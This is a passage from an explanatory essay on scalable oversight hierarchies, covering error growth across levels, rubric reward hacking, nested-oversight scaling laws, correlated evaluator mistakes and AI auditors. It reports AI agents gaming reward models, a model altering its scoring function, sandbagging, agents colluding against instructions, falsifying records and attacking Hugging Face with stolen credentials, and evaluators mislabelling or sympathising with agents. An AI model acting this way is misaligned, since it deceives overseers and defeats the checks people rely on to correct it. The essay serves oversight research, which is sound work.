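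Weak-to-strong training suits work that resembles what the model has already seen, but the hierarchy is meant for work that people have never been able to judge. The best recent scores do not establish that the training will carry over to such work, since the method that worked best for Anthropic's AI researchers on chat preferences did much worse on code.

A builder could combine weak-to-strong training with evaluation assistance at the first level, since assistance improves the labels and weak-to-strong training is meant to get more out of the labels available. The danger is that when A(1) disagrees with its human teachers, they cannot easily tell without known answers whether it has avoided their mistakes or learned the wrong thing.

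### Principles in writing

People can also write down what they want and let a model apply it. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. The model's comparisons then replace many of the human comparisons used to train a reward model. The list is short enough to read, so people can argue about a principle, change it and train again, which is much harder with tens of thousands of individual verdicts.

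But a list of principles does not remove the need for human judgement. As Burns and colleagues point out, constitutional AI still begins with a phase of training on human feedback, so the model that applies the principles has already learned from raters. An instruction to prefer the more accurate answer also helps only if the model can tell which answer is more accurate. If raters have taught it to favour confident answers with invented evidence, it may apply the principle and still choose the wrong answer.

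In two of the short hierarchies tested against known answers, the written standard needed reliable verdicts to support it. DeepSeek's verifier learned to apply a short grading scheme from mathematicians' grades, and Lyu and colleagues' rubrics worked better after the researchers trained them against known outcomes.

### A small core of corrigible reasoning

Paul Christiano suggested a base other than a person. In the online discussion of the 2018 proposal, one of its authors asked him how recursive reward modelling fitted with his own work on iterated amplification. Christiano replied that a human is not essential to iterated amplification, and that he thought it reasonably likely that people would start instead from a simple "core" for corrigible reasoning. A corrigible system accepts correction and does not try to prevent people from changing it.

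The core would only have to reason in a way that keeps the growing system open to correction. It would need little knowledge, since repeated amplification would supply the ability, and its mistakes would matter less because people could still fix them later. Human raters can't guarantee that the system stays open to correction, because they may be stubborn or inconsistent, and an agent that learns from their approval can learn to hide its errors from them. Christiano still expected the finished systems to interact with people extensively.

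Christiano mentioned the idea of a corrigible core as an aside, without giving a design for one or a way to recognise one. To check that a candidate is corrigible, people would have to evaluate its reasoning or behaviour, so they would again be judging an unverified system without help. This might be easier if the core were small enough to examine completely, but modern language models are large and complex. Christiano also suggested designing the amplification step to work from any starting point. That would solve the bootstrapping problem outright, but later levels would have to repair every defect of the first.

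### Defects that later levels could repair

Some defects in the feedback at the base should fade by themselves. If raters' mistakes follow no pattern, a reward model can learn little from them, and the strong students that disagreed with their teachers' errors suggest that capable models can partly overcome such noise. Misunderstood feedback can also be repaired in principle, because people can explain what they meant in a richer form once the model can understand the explanation.

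Assistance can help people notice flaws that they overlook but recognise when somebody points them out, as it did with some of the planted flaws in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. A later level can therefore correct some of what an earlier level missed, provided its critics look for flaws the earlier raters had not thought of.

Consistent errors are harder to remove. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of linear regression, finds that a student strongly dampens its teacher's errors in patterns it barely learns itself, but copies them directly in patterns it learns well. If the teacher cannot represent some aspect of the task, this limits the student too, even if the student could have learned that aspect from better labels. Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, so these results are a guide to what to look for, not a prediction.

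*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), another theoretical study, concludes that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from, because a student filters out some errors and absorbs others. A careless rater whose mistakes are scattered could be a better teacher than a careful one who always makes the same mistake. It would therefore make sense for a builder with limited expert time to spend less of it on lowering the overall error rate and more on finding the mistakes that raters share.

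Training a model on human approval turns raters' scattered weaknesses into consistent errors. The reading model's bad arguments failed in various ways before training, and raters noticed many of them, but after training its arguments failed in the ways that raters missed. If such a model became A(1), people would rely on its explanations to judge A(2)'s work, even though it had learned to produce explanations that they accept. Adding another level would give them more of these explanations and might make them more confident.

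A hidden aim in the original pretrained model would be even harder to correct. Like the lenient reviewer, an assistant could slant its help in a way that nobody could detect from a single comparison, and the levels above would then learn from verdicts that already contained the slant. Those levels could correct it only with evidence that had not passed through A(1), such as an error that somebody planted without telling A(1) or a result that people can check for themselves.

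## Whether errors grow as levels are added

Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's errors grow or shrink as they pass up the hierarchy. The inductive argument holds only if they stay bounded. Whether they grow depends on how much error each level inherits from the level below and how much it adds.

### An illustration with two numbers

Let e(k) be the share of wrong verdicts at level k. Suppose each level passes on a times the error of the level below it and adds an error b of its own:

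e(k) = a × e(k−1) + b

If a is less than 1, the error approaches b / (1 − a) as the builder adds levels. If a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. The table shows the error when every level adds 2% and the first level inherits no error. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in a real hierarchy.

| Value of a | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
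| 0.5 | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 2% | 7.3% | 14.9% | 51.9% | Keeps growing |

The builder can add as many levels as they like when a is 0.5, but when a is 1.2, about half of the verdicts at the tenth level are wrong. This problem is hard to detect in a short hierarchy, because the error at the third level is 5.4% when a is 0.9 and 7.3% when a is 1.2, and a small test could easily miss the difference. A bounded error can also be too large to accept, like the 20% in the second row.

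One reason *a* might exceed 1 is that a verdict can rest on several pieces of assistance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses models that learn from labels assembled from their own answers to simpler problems. It similarly divides the error into an inherited part, which is the chance that at least one of the simpler answers is wrong, and an added part, which is the error that remains when all of them are right. In long addition, for instance, a model can add each block of digits correctly and still get the total wrong if a digit carries from one block to the next, so the method discards such cases.

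Suppose a person needs five answers from an assistant to reach a verdict, and each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. At least one will be wrong in 9.6% of cases. If any wrong answer makes the verdict wrong, a is nearly 5. If the person notices most wrong answers, or if the verdict would still be right despite one of them, a may be well under 1.

### Agents that exploit their evaluators

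The illustration keeps *a* fixed, but training tends to raise it because the agent learns to produce more of the work that its evaluator wrongly rewards. An evaluator that is wrong about 2% of ordinary work may therefore be wrong about a much larger share of the trained agent's work.

For *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine Atari games, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had been learning alongside them, although a finished reward model ought to make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they learned to exploit the frozen model.

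Language models that grade written answers can have the same problem. Developers often have such a judge score answers against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They also had three stronger models from different developers grade its answers, but did not use those grades in training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

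With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. By the end, the agent's answers did not actually meet most of the criteria they were newly getting credit for. Ordinary testing would have given little hint of this, because the same judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. The two percentages have different denominators, but the contrast shows why a builder cannot assume that an evaluator's error rate on ordinary work will hold in training. Agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points on the medical questions.

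With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend. This suggests that errors need not grow if the evaluator is good enough. However, both judges were probably at least as capable as the 7-billion-parameter agent, whereas a hierarchy may have to use evaluators that are weaker than the agents they judge.

Even with the better judge, the trained agent's answers became less accurate, concise and relevant, though more complete. Strong models grading with the rubric preferred them, but strong models judging overall quality without it preferred the original model's answers. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so an evaluator that applied it perfectly would still have passed this error on.

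Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had a stronger model grade answers to separate benchmark questions. On the medical benchmark, both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias towards generosity or strictness could not make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge's errors might still have changed as the agent changed, but Yang and colleagues also found that the agent's answers became more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with it exploiting the rubric.

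The researchers trained on the weaker judge because the stronger one costs 20 times as much, which is also why developers train on weaker judges. The top level of a hierarchy would have no stronger judge whose scores could reveal the peak.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an agent discovers flaws in its reward by planting some deliberately. They gave the agent extra reward for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a certain layout or praise for its own answer. They tried four such biases on two kinds of task, and the agent learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to find a bias sooner if the irrelevant feature often appeared in good answers anyway, probably because training then reinforced the feature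 and the good answers together.

Training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered the model's score on a healthcare benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with no planted bias raised it to 47.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two combinations where no exploitation appeared, the agent only needed more time. An evaluator can thus seem reliable for hundreds of steps and then fail quickly, so a test early in the training of A(k) is weak evidence of how well its evaluator will hold up later.

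### What keeps errors from growing

#### New feedback during training

The oldest remedy is to keep correcting the evaluator while the agent learns. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Most of the feedback used to update the other reward models came from a program that knew the real game score, so the agent could not fool the rater.

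Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a similar remedy on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest agent's answers, trained a new reward model on those comparisons, and trained the agent against it. The agent generally exploited the reward model less with each round. For most versions of the method, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth.

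Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than training it on the latest ones alone. Restarting the agent from its original state in each round was reliable, but limited how far the agent could improve. Agents that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from exploits they had already learned. If a builder finds and fixes a flaw in A(k-1), retraining A(k) from the beginning may therefore be safer than continuing with the existing agent.

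These models were small. A larger reward model also stood in for the human raters, so the new feedback was correct by definition. In a hierarchy, the feedback meant to correct A(k)'s reward model comes from people who rely on A(k-1). It can remove the errors that those people notice with A(k-1)'s help, but it will repeat any that they and A(k-1) both miss.

#### Several evaluators instead of one

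Leike and colleagues also suggest ensembles, in which several evaluators judge the same work. To fool them, an agent has to find a flaw that most of them share, or one serious enough to outweigh the other verdicts. Wolf and colleagues note that averaging the scores of several reward models had brought only limited improvement in earlier research, and they also tried using the lowest score. Ibarz and colleagues tried using disagreement within an ensemble to find the clips that most needed human feedback, but choosing clips at random worked just as well.

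Yang and colleagues tried a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. At each training step they left out about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at random, so that no single loophole would raise the score every time. When they dropped half the criteria in science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5, and its average over the last third of training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. The corresponding gain on the medical benchmark was only two points. Varying the criteria slowed the growth of the error but did not stop it, and it could not correct for criteria missing from the rubric.

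#### Looking for the mistakes first

A third remedy is to find an evaluator's weaknesses before the agent does. Leike and colleagues propose training agents to search for ways to exploit a reward model. People would review what the agents find and add it to the reward model's training data. They warn that even if this works, it could require more human feedback than is practical to collect. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics, using an adversarial search to repair their defects before reinforcement learning begins.

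CriticGPT and DeepSeek's proof verifier show that builders can train models to do this kind of search. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic also delayed exploitation of the judge, though the critic needed a word limit to stop it from exploiting the judge too.

#### Stopping in time

If exploitation begins only after a period of real improvement, a builder can avoid much of it by stopping training early. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal for when to stop that needs no stronger judge. The agent writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the agent learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training even though the judge's scores kept rising. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best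 value within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' grades peaked.

This is one of the few tools here that would still be available at the top of a hierarchy. It shows when the agent has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric has the right criteria.

#### Errors that the next agent does not learn

Some errors disappear between levels without any effort from the builder, because a strong student does not copy all its teacher's mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a possible reason. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so if the correct rule is simpler than the teacher's errors, the student may learn the rule without the errors. The same tendency would make the student more likely to learn an error that is simpler than the correct rule. For example, "longer answers are better" is easier to learn than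 what makes a medical answer accurate.

### The chance of passing every level

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a whole chain of overseers will succeed. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model that is stronger still. If every step has to succeed, the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

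They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, which they call the Guard and the Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

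Engels and colleagues use a model's Chatbot Arena rating to measure its general ability, and rate its skill at each game separately. They assume that the game rating changes with general ability in three stages. While a model is too weak to understand the game, a small increase in general ability doesn't raise its game rating. Beyond a certain point, the game rating rises linearly with general ability, and the slope is the number of points the model gains in the game for each point of general ability. Once the model plays as well as possible, its game rating levels off. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game before turning to games that resemble oversight.

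#### A worked example

Suppose both slopes are 1. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and T the gap between their ratings in the game. If the chain covers D in n equal steps, its chance of success is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((T − D + D/n) / 400))]^n

In one of their examples, D is 500 and T is 300.

- With one step, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time.
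- With two steps, each overseer is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time. Both succeed in 18% of cases.
- With three steps, each overseer is 33 points ahead and succeeds 55% of the time. All three succeed in 16% of cases.

Two steps are therefore best. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer to win, but every extra step is another chance to fail. In this example, an overseer would be 200 points ahead of an opponent of the same general ability, which gives it a 76% chance of winning. Its chance of winning any single step can't exceed 76%, however small the steps are, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

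#### When more levels help

The overseer's lead over an opponent of equal general ability largely determines how many levels are worth having. The next table applies the formula to the same 500-point general gap with different leads.

| Overseer's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
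| 400 points | 36.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 47.4% |

If the overseer has no lead over an equally able opponent, extra levels only do harm. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the two are evenly matched, and their calculations suggest the same when the opponent has the advantage. When the overseer has a very large lead, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10) / 400, where D is the gap in general ability, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number is then nine. In some of the cases they calculated, extra steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

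The design of the oversight task therefore matters more than the number of levels. A hierarchy can have many levels if checking is much easier than deceiving, but if it is no easier, adding levels to narrow the capability gap between them won't make the oversight work.

When the slopes are unequal, the result depends on whether overseers or their opponents gain more from general ability. If overseers gain more, later steps become safer, and the best number of steps rises with the gap. If opponents gain more, overseers may start with a lead but lose it at later steps, so a few steps can help over a moderate gap but not over a large one.

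#### Four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from matches between up to 14 language models. They then calculated the chance of success for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
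| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | Opponents improved quickly, overseers only slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improved, opponents hardly changed | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, though it is much higher than the figures for the other games. Most of the slopes are more encouraging, because in three of the four games overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. Even in Backdoor Code, where more capable models were better at producing flawed programs that still worked, those programs were no harder to recognise as suspicious. Success rates at a gap of 400 points are low because the first overseers start so far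 behind, and the rates fall further as the gap widens.

A builder would also have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of systems. If one failure means a permanent loss of control, the risks add up across generations as they do within a chain. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of avoiding any failure drops below one half after seven generations.

#### Limits of the estimate

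The success rates are more useful for comparing games than for predicting what would happen in a real hierarchy. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart in general ability, so estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assumed that no player's skill reaches a plateau. They ran the games in early 2025, and the slopes may have changed with the more capable models released since.

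The opponents were ordinary models prompted to resist oversight. Training might make them considerably better at it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studied models that had learned in training to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks, and tested whether monitors of three sizes could detect this from the models' written reasoning. Larger monitors detected more, although one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. More capable cheaters were harder to catch because their reasoning was more convincing. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater ability did not make the flaws harder to notice. The difference suggests that games with prompted opponents may understate how much opponents gain from greater ability.

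Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and then multiplied the results, which assumes that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors larger or smaller. The formula underestimates the risk of failure if a model can win its overseer's trust and then, as overseer, let the next model through. It also counts any failure as final, so it overestimates the risk if a later check can expose a bad overseer, as new feedback exposed the exploits in Atari.

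A follow-up, *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), builds on this framework to study deception in negotiations between language models of unequal ability. It repeats the estimates for nested oversight but does not test a chain of overseers, so it cannot show whether the product formula predicts what happens over several steps.

### Chains of trained models

Researchers have tested chains in which each model simply labels training data for the next. These are easier to study than chains of oversight because the final model can be scored on a test with known answers. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models helped considerably only in chess, and concluded that such a chain would not be enough on its own to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

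Two other studies reached different conclusions about how much an intermediate teacher protects the student. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) measured how often a strong model misbehaved in cases its weak supervisor did not understand. Adding a model of intermediate ability between the two made the student perform better and deceive its supervisor less, possibly because the intermediate model understood some of the cases that the weakest one did not. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), an intermediate model also gave the student some protection, but the student still inherited too many of the weak teacher's errors for the extra step to be clearly worthwhile.

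*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a much longer chain, in which an AI agent trained models to label satellite images. The agent had correct labels for six images and no labels for another 4,194. In each of eight generations, it used the best model so far to label the unlabelled images, then trained a new model on those labels. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones, rose in every generation, from 56.7 to 61.9 out of 100. The last model scored nine points higher than the best one trained on the six labelled images alone.

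Errors did not build up over these eight steps, but a separate program scored every candidate against correct answers that the agent could not see, and the agent started a new generation only when the score had improved. Some models may have inherited or added errors, but they were never used as teachers. A builder could copy this arrangement for tasks with checkable results. The result gives no estimate of a for the levels above those, where the only available check is another evaluator.

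## Whether evaluators fail independently of the agents they judge

Builders who cannot check work against known answers often add more evaluators. This helps only to the extent that the new evaluators catch flaws the existing ones miss. Suppose three evaluators each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given flaw 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, together they will still miss 10%, the same as one evaluator alone.

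Real evaluators probably fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, some flaws are invisible to every evaluator, and each evaluator misses the remaining flaws independently, at whatever rate keeps its total miss rate at 10%. The figures in the table come from this model, not from real evaluators.

| Flaws invisible to all | Missed by both of two evaluators | Missed by all three | Missed by all ten |
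|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, three evaluators all miss the same flaw about ten times as often as independent ones would. But any two of them jointly miss 1.8% of flaws instead of 1%, a difference that a small test would not detect. Adding evaluators can never reduce the share of flaws that they all miss below 1%. This illustrates Mahran's point that an extra monitor helps only if it separates cases that the others confuse.

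The evaluator's errors also need to be independent of the agent's. An agent that is trying to do good work will correct the flaws it notices, so most remaining flaws are ones it overlooked. An evaluator with similar training may overlook them too, even if it catches 90% of flaws in other people's work.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of how similar their mistakes are, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA:

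CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance predicts, and the maximum is 1. Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them by chance, so if they agree on 90%, their score is about 0.46. Two models that are each right only half the time would agree on about 33% by chance, so the same 90% agreement gives a score of 0.85. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also distinguishes shared mistakes made with high confidence from those made with low confidence.

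Goel and colleagues used it to study AI judges. Earlier research had found that language models favour their own answers, and some leaderboards deal with this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. To see whether judges also favour other models that resemble them, the researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct ones.

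All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of answers from its 7-billion-parameter relative as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models both resemble capable judges and deserve better marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges.

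These are correlations. Goel and colleagues say that testing for causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem. But the pattern is what one would expect if a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Training an agent on such a judge would reward the misconceptions the two share.

Differences between models also helped when one trained another. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The students' accuracy started at 75.1% and rose 7.4 points when they trained on the weak teachers' labels, compared with 11.2 points on correct labels.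 They also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. The weak teacher had therefore passed on some knowledge as well as drawing out what the student already knew.

The most worrying result for a hierarchy is that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance agreement. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. A preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

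If this continues, evaluators from different companies will become less able to catch one another's mistakes just as people come to rely on them more. However, the study used openly available models from early 2025 or before, and results on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about mistakes in a long research project. Whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company was still an open question in October 2026, when Hall and Thompson (2026) wrote in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that they were only beginning to study it.

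### Evaluators that depend on the agent's account

Evaluators with different training can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who used methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry to look for weaknesses in how AI companies supervise their coding agents. The analysis was based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

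An agent that submits code for review also submits an explanation of what the code does and why. Even a careful reviewer tends to accept that explanation, which makes the review less independent. Over several months, reviewers also come to judge what looks normal by the agents' own code, documentation and tests. If the agents consistently overlook some kind of error, the tests that should catch it can then miss it too.

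Human review does little to limit this, because people read little of the work. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says that a frontier reasoning model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. Because of this delay, a warning may arrive after someone has approved the code. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week from a system with several layers of monitoring.

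A builder could reduce this dependence by having one evaluator judge the work before it sees the agent's explanation. But that evaluator would have to infer what the agent was trying to do, and it may misunderstand unusual but correct work.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which tests advanced AI systems, gives an unusually frank account of the problems of using AI to find out what happened. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

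The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed nested groups of further agents. In effect, they used an improvised hierarchy of evaluators on a real case. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used roughly $400,000 in free credits.

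The analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated the relevance of each passage from 1 to 5. Other analysts then read the top-rated passages along with random samples, and wrote reports for the investigators. These reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several searches. They also found that the reports were hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important results.

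Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records. After the investigators came across examples, a dedicated search and follow-up work found at least 96 cases of successful falsification.

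The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it made the same kind of mistake more strongly. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

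The analysts were also closely related to some of the agents they judged, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation can't show whether this caused the sympathetic readings, because it didn't compare the analysts with models from another developer.

METR could check some of the analysis against known times. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the analysts estimated this from moments when an agent had looked up the date. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times and compared them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. However, stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the test, and a few estimates elsewhere were hours off.

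The analysts used a similar check to find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, they had traced only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6, so the analysts had missed half of the traceable messages, but both results showed that most of the transcripts were missing. In the final set, the analysts found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and a likely author for 6 more.

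The investigators had no comparable check for an agent's motives or for how sophisticated its cooperation was. They read selected passages themselves, but often had to defer to the analysts because the passages were hard to interpret without the surrounding context. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say they could not have done such an investigation in the time available without AI.

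### How many cases AI auditors catch

METR had no answer key for the attack, so it could not calculate what share of the misconduct its analysts had missed. Hall and Thompson measured the share missed in older transcripts that people had already labelled. These came from MALT, a METR collection in which AI agents work on programming and research tasks. Some of the agents cheated. Others sandbagged, usually because researchers had told them to sabotage the task. The researchers then removed that instruction from the record of the agents' reasoning.

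Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to audit these transcripts. They set the alarm threshold so that each auditor would wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts. The strongest auditors then caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had altered the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and every auditor recognised this as cheating.

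A lower threshold catches more misconduct but produces more false alarms. When misconduct is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can waste a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose a company audits 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of these but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company spends 96 hours on checking, including more than 82 on false alarms, and still misses 20 cases. This hypothetical example illustrates why Hall and Thompson do not consider the auditors adequate where people need to catch nearly every case.

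They find them much more useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If the error rates are known, one can correct for them:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, so the estimate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%, which is correct. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 5% in the company's own transcripts, the auditor would flag about 6.2% of them and the same calculation would give 1.7%.

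The detection rates also depend on the kind of misconduct in the test. Sandbagging that a model was told to do may be easier to recognise than sandbagging it does without instruction. The human labels can also miss misconduct, because a trick that fooled both the labellers and the auditors would count as innocent behaviour.

### Deliberate collusion

An evaluator may miss a flaw because of a blind spot, or it may notice the flaw and collude by not reporting it. These problems need different remedies. Better training or more time may help an evaluator notice more flaws, but neither gives it a reason to report them. Collusion also makes tests less informative, because an evaluator that recognises that an error was planted could report it and stay silent about a real one. Its score would then not measure its honesty.

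In 2026, Anthropic published simulations of high-stakes work in which AI models sometimes deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. A builder therefore cannot assume that a model's reports on AI behaviour are always honest.

The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can cooperate against their instructions without being told to. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR's analysts searched for agents that tried to warn people and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The agents were taking part in the cheating and had no instruction to monitor one another, so this is weak evidence about how a dedicated evaluator would behave. But it suggests that builders should not rely on agents to report each other unprompted.

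METR did not notice its analysts lying, but it was not confident that it would have. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself cooperated with other agents on work it knew to be forbidden, and the investigators worried that reading the transcripts might make the analysts more likely to think of colluding. The misleading account of the malicious code change could have come from sympathy for the agent, poor judgement or deliberate concealment, and the investigators had no specific evidence that it was intentional.

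If the evaluator and the agent are rewarded separately, the evaluator gains nothing from being lenient. This removes one motive for collusion, though any motive the models acquired earlier in training can remain.

### Evaluators from different developers

Using models from several developers is the most direct way to reduce shared mistakes. In support of this, Goel and colleagues found that judges were less biased towards models that differed from them, but their study also suggests that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A builder should therefore choose evaluators by measuring which flaws they miss in common. A less accurate evaluator may be worth adding if it catches flaws that the others overlook.

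Models from different developers should also find it harder to collude, since they have less training in common. There is little evidence for this. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were all OpenAI models, so the incident does not show how readily models from different companies would cooperate.

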